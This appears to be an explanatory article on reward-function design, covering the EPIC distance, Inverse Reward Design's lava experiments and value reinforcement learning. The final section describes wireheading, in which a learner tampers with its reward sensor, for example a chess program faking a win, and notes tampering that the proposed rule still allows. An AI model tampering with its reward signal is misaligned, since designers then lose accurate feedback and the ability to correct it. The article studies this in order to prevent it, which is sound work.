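A designer may want to know whether two reward functions favor the same behavior. Comparing their numbers directly is misleading, since one may be a rescaled or shaped version of the other. Training a learner on each and comparing the results can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A above C and C above B. A learner trained on either reward chooses A, so the test finds no difference. If A later becomes unreachable, a learner trained on the learned reward chooses C, the user's last choice.

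Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares the rewards without training anything. It first replaces each reward R with a standardised version:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The average E runs over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If someone has added a potential-based bonus to R, the extra terms cancel it. For instance, raising the potential of s′ by 1 adds γ to R(s, a, s′) and subtracts γ from the average of γR(s′, A, S′). EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

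distance = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

The distance is 0 when ρ is 1, about 0.71 when the rewards are uncorrelated and 1 when they are exact opposites. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling all the rewards doesn't change the distance.

EPIC therefore ignores potential-based shaping, multiplying the reward by a positive number, and adding a constant to the reward at every step. Gleave and colleagues designed it this way because none of these changes affects the best behaviour in a task that goes on forever with γ below 1. In a task that ends, adding a constant can change the best behaviour, and EPIC cannot detect this.

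For example, with γ = 0.9, adding a constant 1.2 to the reward in the corridor looks like shaping with a potential of −12 in every state, because 0.9 × (−12) + 12 = 1.2. But safe shaping requires a potential of 0 at the goal, so the added reward for entering it would be 12 instead of 1.2. Without that larger reward, the learner has a reason to stay away from the goal. A designer who uses EPIC for such a task should either include the steps after the episode ends or check the constant separately.

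A small distance does limit how much return a learner can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other. The limit is:

loss of return ≤ 16K × (size of the reward) × distance/(1 − γ)

K measures how well the chosen transitions cover what the two best policies do. If a transition has a 20% probability at some time step under one of these policies but makes up only 1% of the chosen transitions, K is at least 20. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier on the reward's size would then be at least 32,000, so the distance has to be tiny for the guarantee to help. A large distance does not prove that anything will go wrong, because in some environments all behaviour earns the same return.

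EPIC also needs a second reward that the designer trusts, which rarely exists outside benchmarks. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient uses a person's ranking of trajectories instead. Potential-based shaping doesn't change this coefficient either, provided that the task never ends and both trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

### The written reward as evidence

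A reward can pass every check and still fail in a situation that the designer never considered. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore have the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment that the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in that training environment:

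P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

The number β represents how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards. The robot then updates its initial belief about the true reward with Bayes' rule.

Suppose the designer wrote a penalty of 0 for crossing grass and for crossing lava. For each terrain, the robot initially considers true penalties of 0 and 10 equally likely, and it assumes the designer could have written either number. The training map had a patch of grass where crossing saved 4, but no lava. Let β be 0.5.

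If the true penalty for grass is 0, writing 0 leads to a true return of 4, and writing 10 leads to a true return of 0 because the robot goes around the grass. The designer would write 0 with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. If the true penalty is 10, writing 0 leads to a true return of 4 − 10 = −6, and the designer would write it with probability e⁻³/(e⁻³ + 1), or 5%. After reading a penalty of 0, the robot assigns only a 5% probability to the true penalty being 10.

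The written penalty for lava had no effect on behaviour in training, so the designer was equally likely to write 0 whatever the true penalty is. The robot's belief about lava therefore stays at 50%, even though the same written number is strong evidence about grass.

Suppose the robot finds lava on a shortcut. If it takes the reward literally, it crosses whenever the shortcut saves anything. If it maximises expected reward, it uses the average penalty of 5, so it crosses only if the shortcut saves more than 5. If it plans for the worst case, it crosses only if the shortcut saves more than 10.

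| Saving from the shortcut | Takes the reward literally | Uses the average cost | Plans for the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Crosses | Goes round | Goes round |
| 7 | Crosses | Crosses | Goes round |
| 12 | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses |

A robot that uses the average would act the same way if it were certain that the penalty for lava was 5, so its uncertainty doesn't affect its choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose worst-case planning for this reason.

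Asking the designer may be better than either. If the shortcut saves 7, crossing has an expected gain of 7 − 5 = 2. A robot that asks first gains 7 if lava carries no penalty and goes round otherwise, for an average gain of 3.5. So an answer is worth up to 1.5 to a robot that would otherwise have crossed. The researchers expect follow-up questions like this to be essential for dealing with mistaken rewards.

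### The lava experiment and its limits

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in grids of dirt, grass, lava and a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while lava covered 5% of the test map. They measured how often the robot entered lava.

In one version, the robot could recognise lava, but the written reward did not penalise it because there was no lava in training. In another, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but one identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. A robot that followed the written reward literally could therefore walk into lava. The robot with inverse reward design had no reason to favour either sensor, so it went to a square that both identified as the target.

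In two harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 measurements of each square. Inverse reward design still reduced the number of runs that entered lava. Both the robot using it and the robot that took the written reward literally did worse when that reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because it reasoned about behaviour on squares that the classifier had already labelled, which made it harder to infer from the raw measurements what the true reward might be and how uncertain to be about it.

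Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold. The robot's choice also depends on which outcome counts as zero. In the example of the shortcut that saves 7, if going round counts as 0, crossing is worth 7 or, at worst, −3, so the robot goes round. If crossing counts as 0, going round is worth 3 or, at worst, −7, so the robot crosses. The researchers had to choose a reference point to avoid such arbitrary results, and the average behaviour from training worked best in their grids.

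The robot also has to work out what behaviour each possible written reward would have produced, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment. The original method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only that the program can update its beliefs about the possible true rewards.

The researchers in the lava experiment drew the rewards at random or set them by hand, so the experiment did not test rewards written by real designers. The study by Booth and colleagues offers some evidence about real designers, but it is mixed. Many participants wrote rewards that worked in easy layouts and failed in hard ones, as inverse reward design would predict if they had the easy layouts in mind. But most participants made a systematic error by judging states one at a time, while the method assumes that designers make random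 errors and usually choose rewards that lead to good behaviour. A robot that relies on this assumption could draw confident conclusions from a number that its designer never meant to be added to others.

Booth and colleagues also describe a 2021 tool by He and Dragan that looks for environments where the written reward leads to the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer. The designer then corrects the reward, so the method does not rely on the robot guessing correctly.

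### When the learner can change the signal

Inverse reward design deals with mistakes in a reward that someone wrote in advance. A learner that receives its rewards while it acts may also be able to interfere with them, which researchers call wireheading. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program clever enough to make its sensor report a win whatever happens on the board.

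A learner that treats reward as evidence can still prefer to tamper with its sensor if it trusts every reading. Suppose it thinks a board position is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. Moving there without tampering has an expected value of 0. If the learner also fixes its sensor at 1, it can predict a reading of 1 and conclude that the position is worth 1, so it prefers to tamper. Everitt and Hutter prove that such a learner values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

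Their solution, value reinforcement learning, gives the learner two separate predictions for each state s that an action might lead to. B(r | s) is the probability that its sensor will report reward r. C(r | s) is the probability that the state is really worth r, according to its beliefs about the true utility function, which assigns a value to each state. The learner may take an action only if the two agree for every reward and every state that the action could lead to:

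B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The honest move passes, because B and C both give 1 and −1 a probability of 50% each. The tampering move fails, because B gives a reading of 1 a probability of 100% while C gives it 50%. The designer does not have to list the ways the learner could tamper with its sensor.

Under this rule, the learner cannot expect an action to shift its beliefs in a favourable direction. It can still learn from what it sees. In Everitt and Hutter's comparison, looking into a fridge can tell you whether there is milk, but deciding to look cannot. The value of a permitted action a becomes:

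V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) Σᵤ C(u) u(s)

Here C(u) is the learner's current belief that u is the true utility function. The sensor's reading no longer appears in the formula, so the learner gains nothing by changing it.

The proof covers a learner that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that at least one action passes the test and that the two predictions match whenever nobody has tampered with the sensor. If the learner's predictions are slightly wrong, actions that involve no tampering could fail the test, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to build beliefs about utility that reliably make the predictions match in those cases. The rule also permits tampering that leaves the predicted frequencies of rewards unchanged.

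The method also assumes that an untampered reward is correct. If the designer forgot about lava and the sensor accurately reports a reward of 0 for crossing it, the learner will conclude that lava is harmless. Inverse reward design addresses that mistake, but it does not protect against a learner that alters the record of what the designer wrote.
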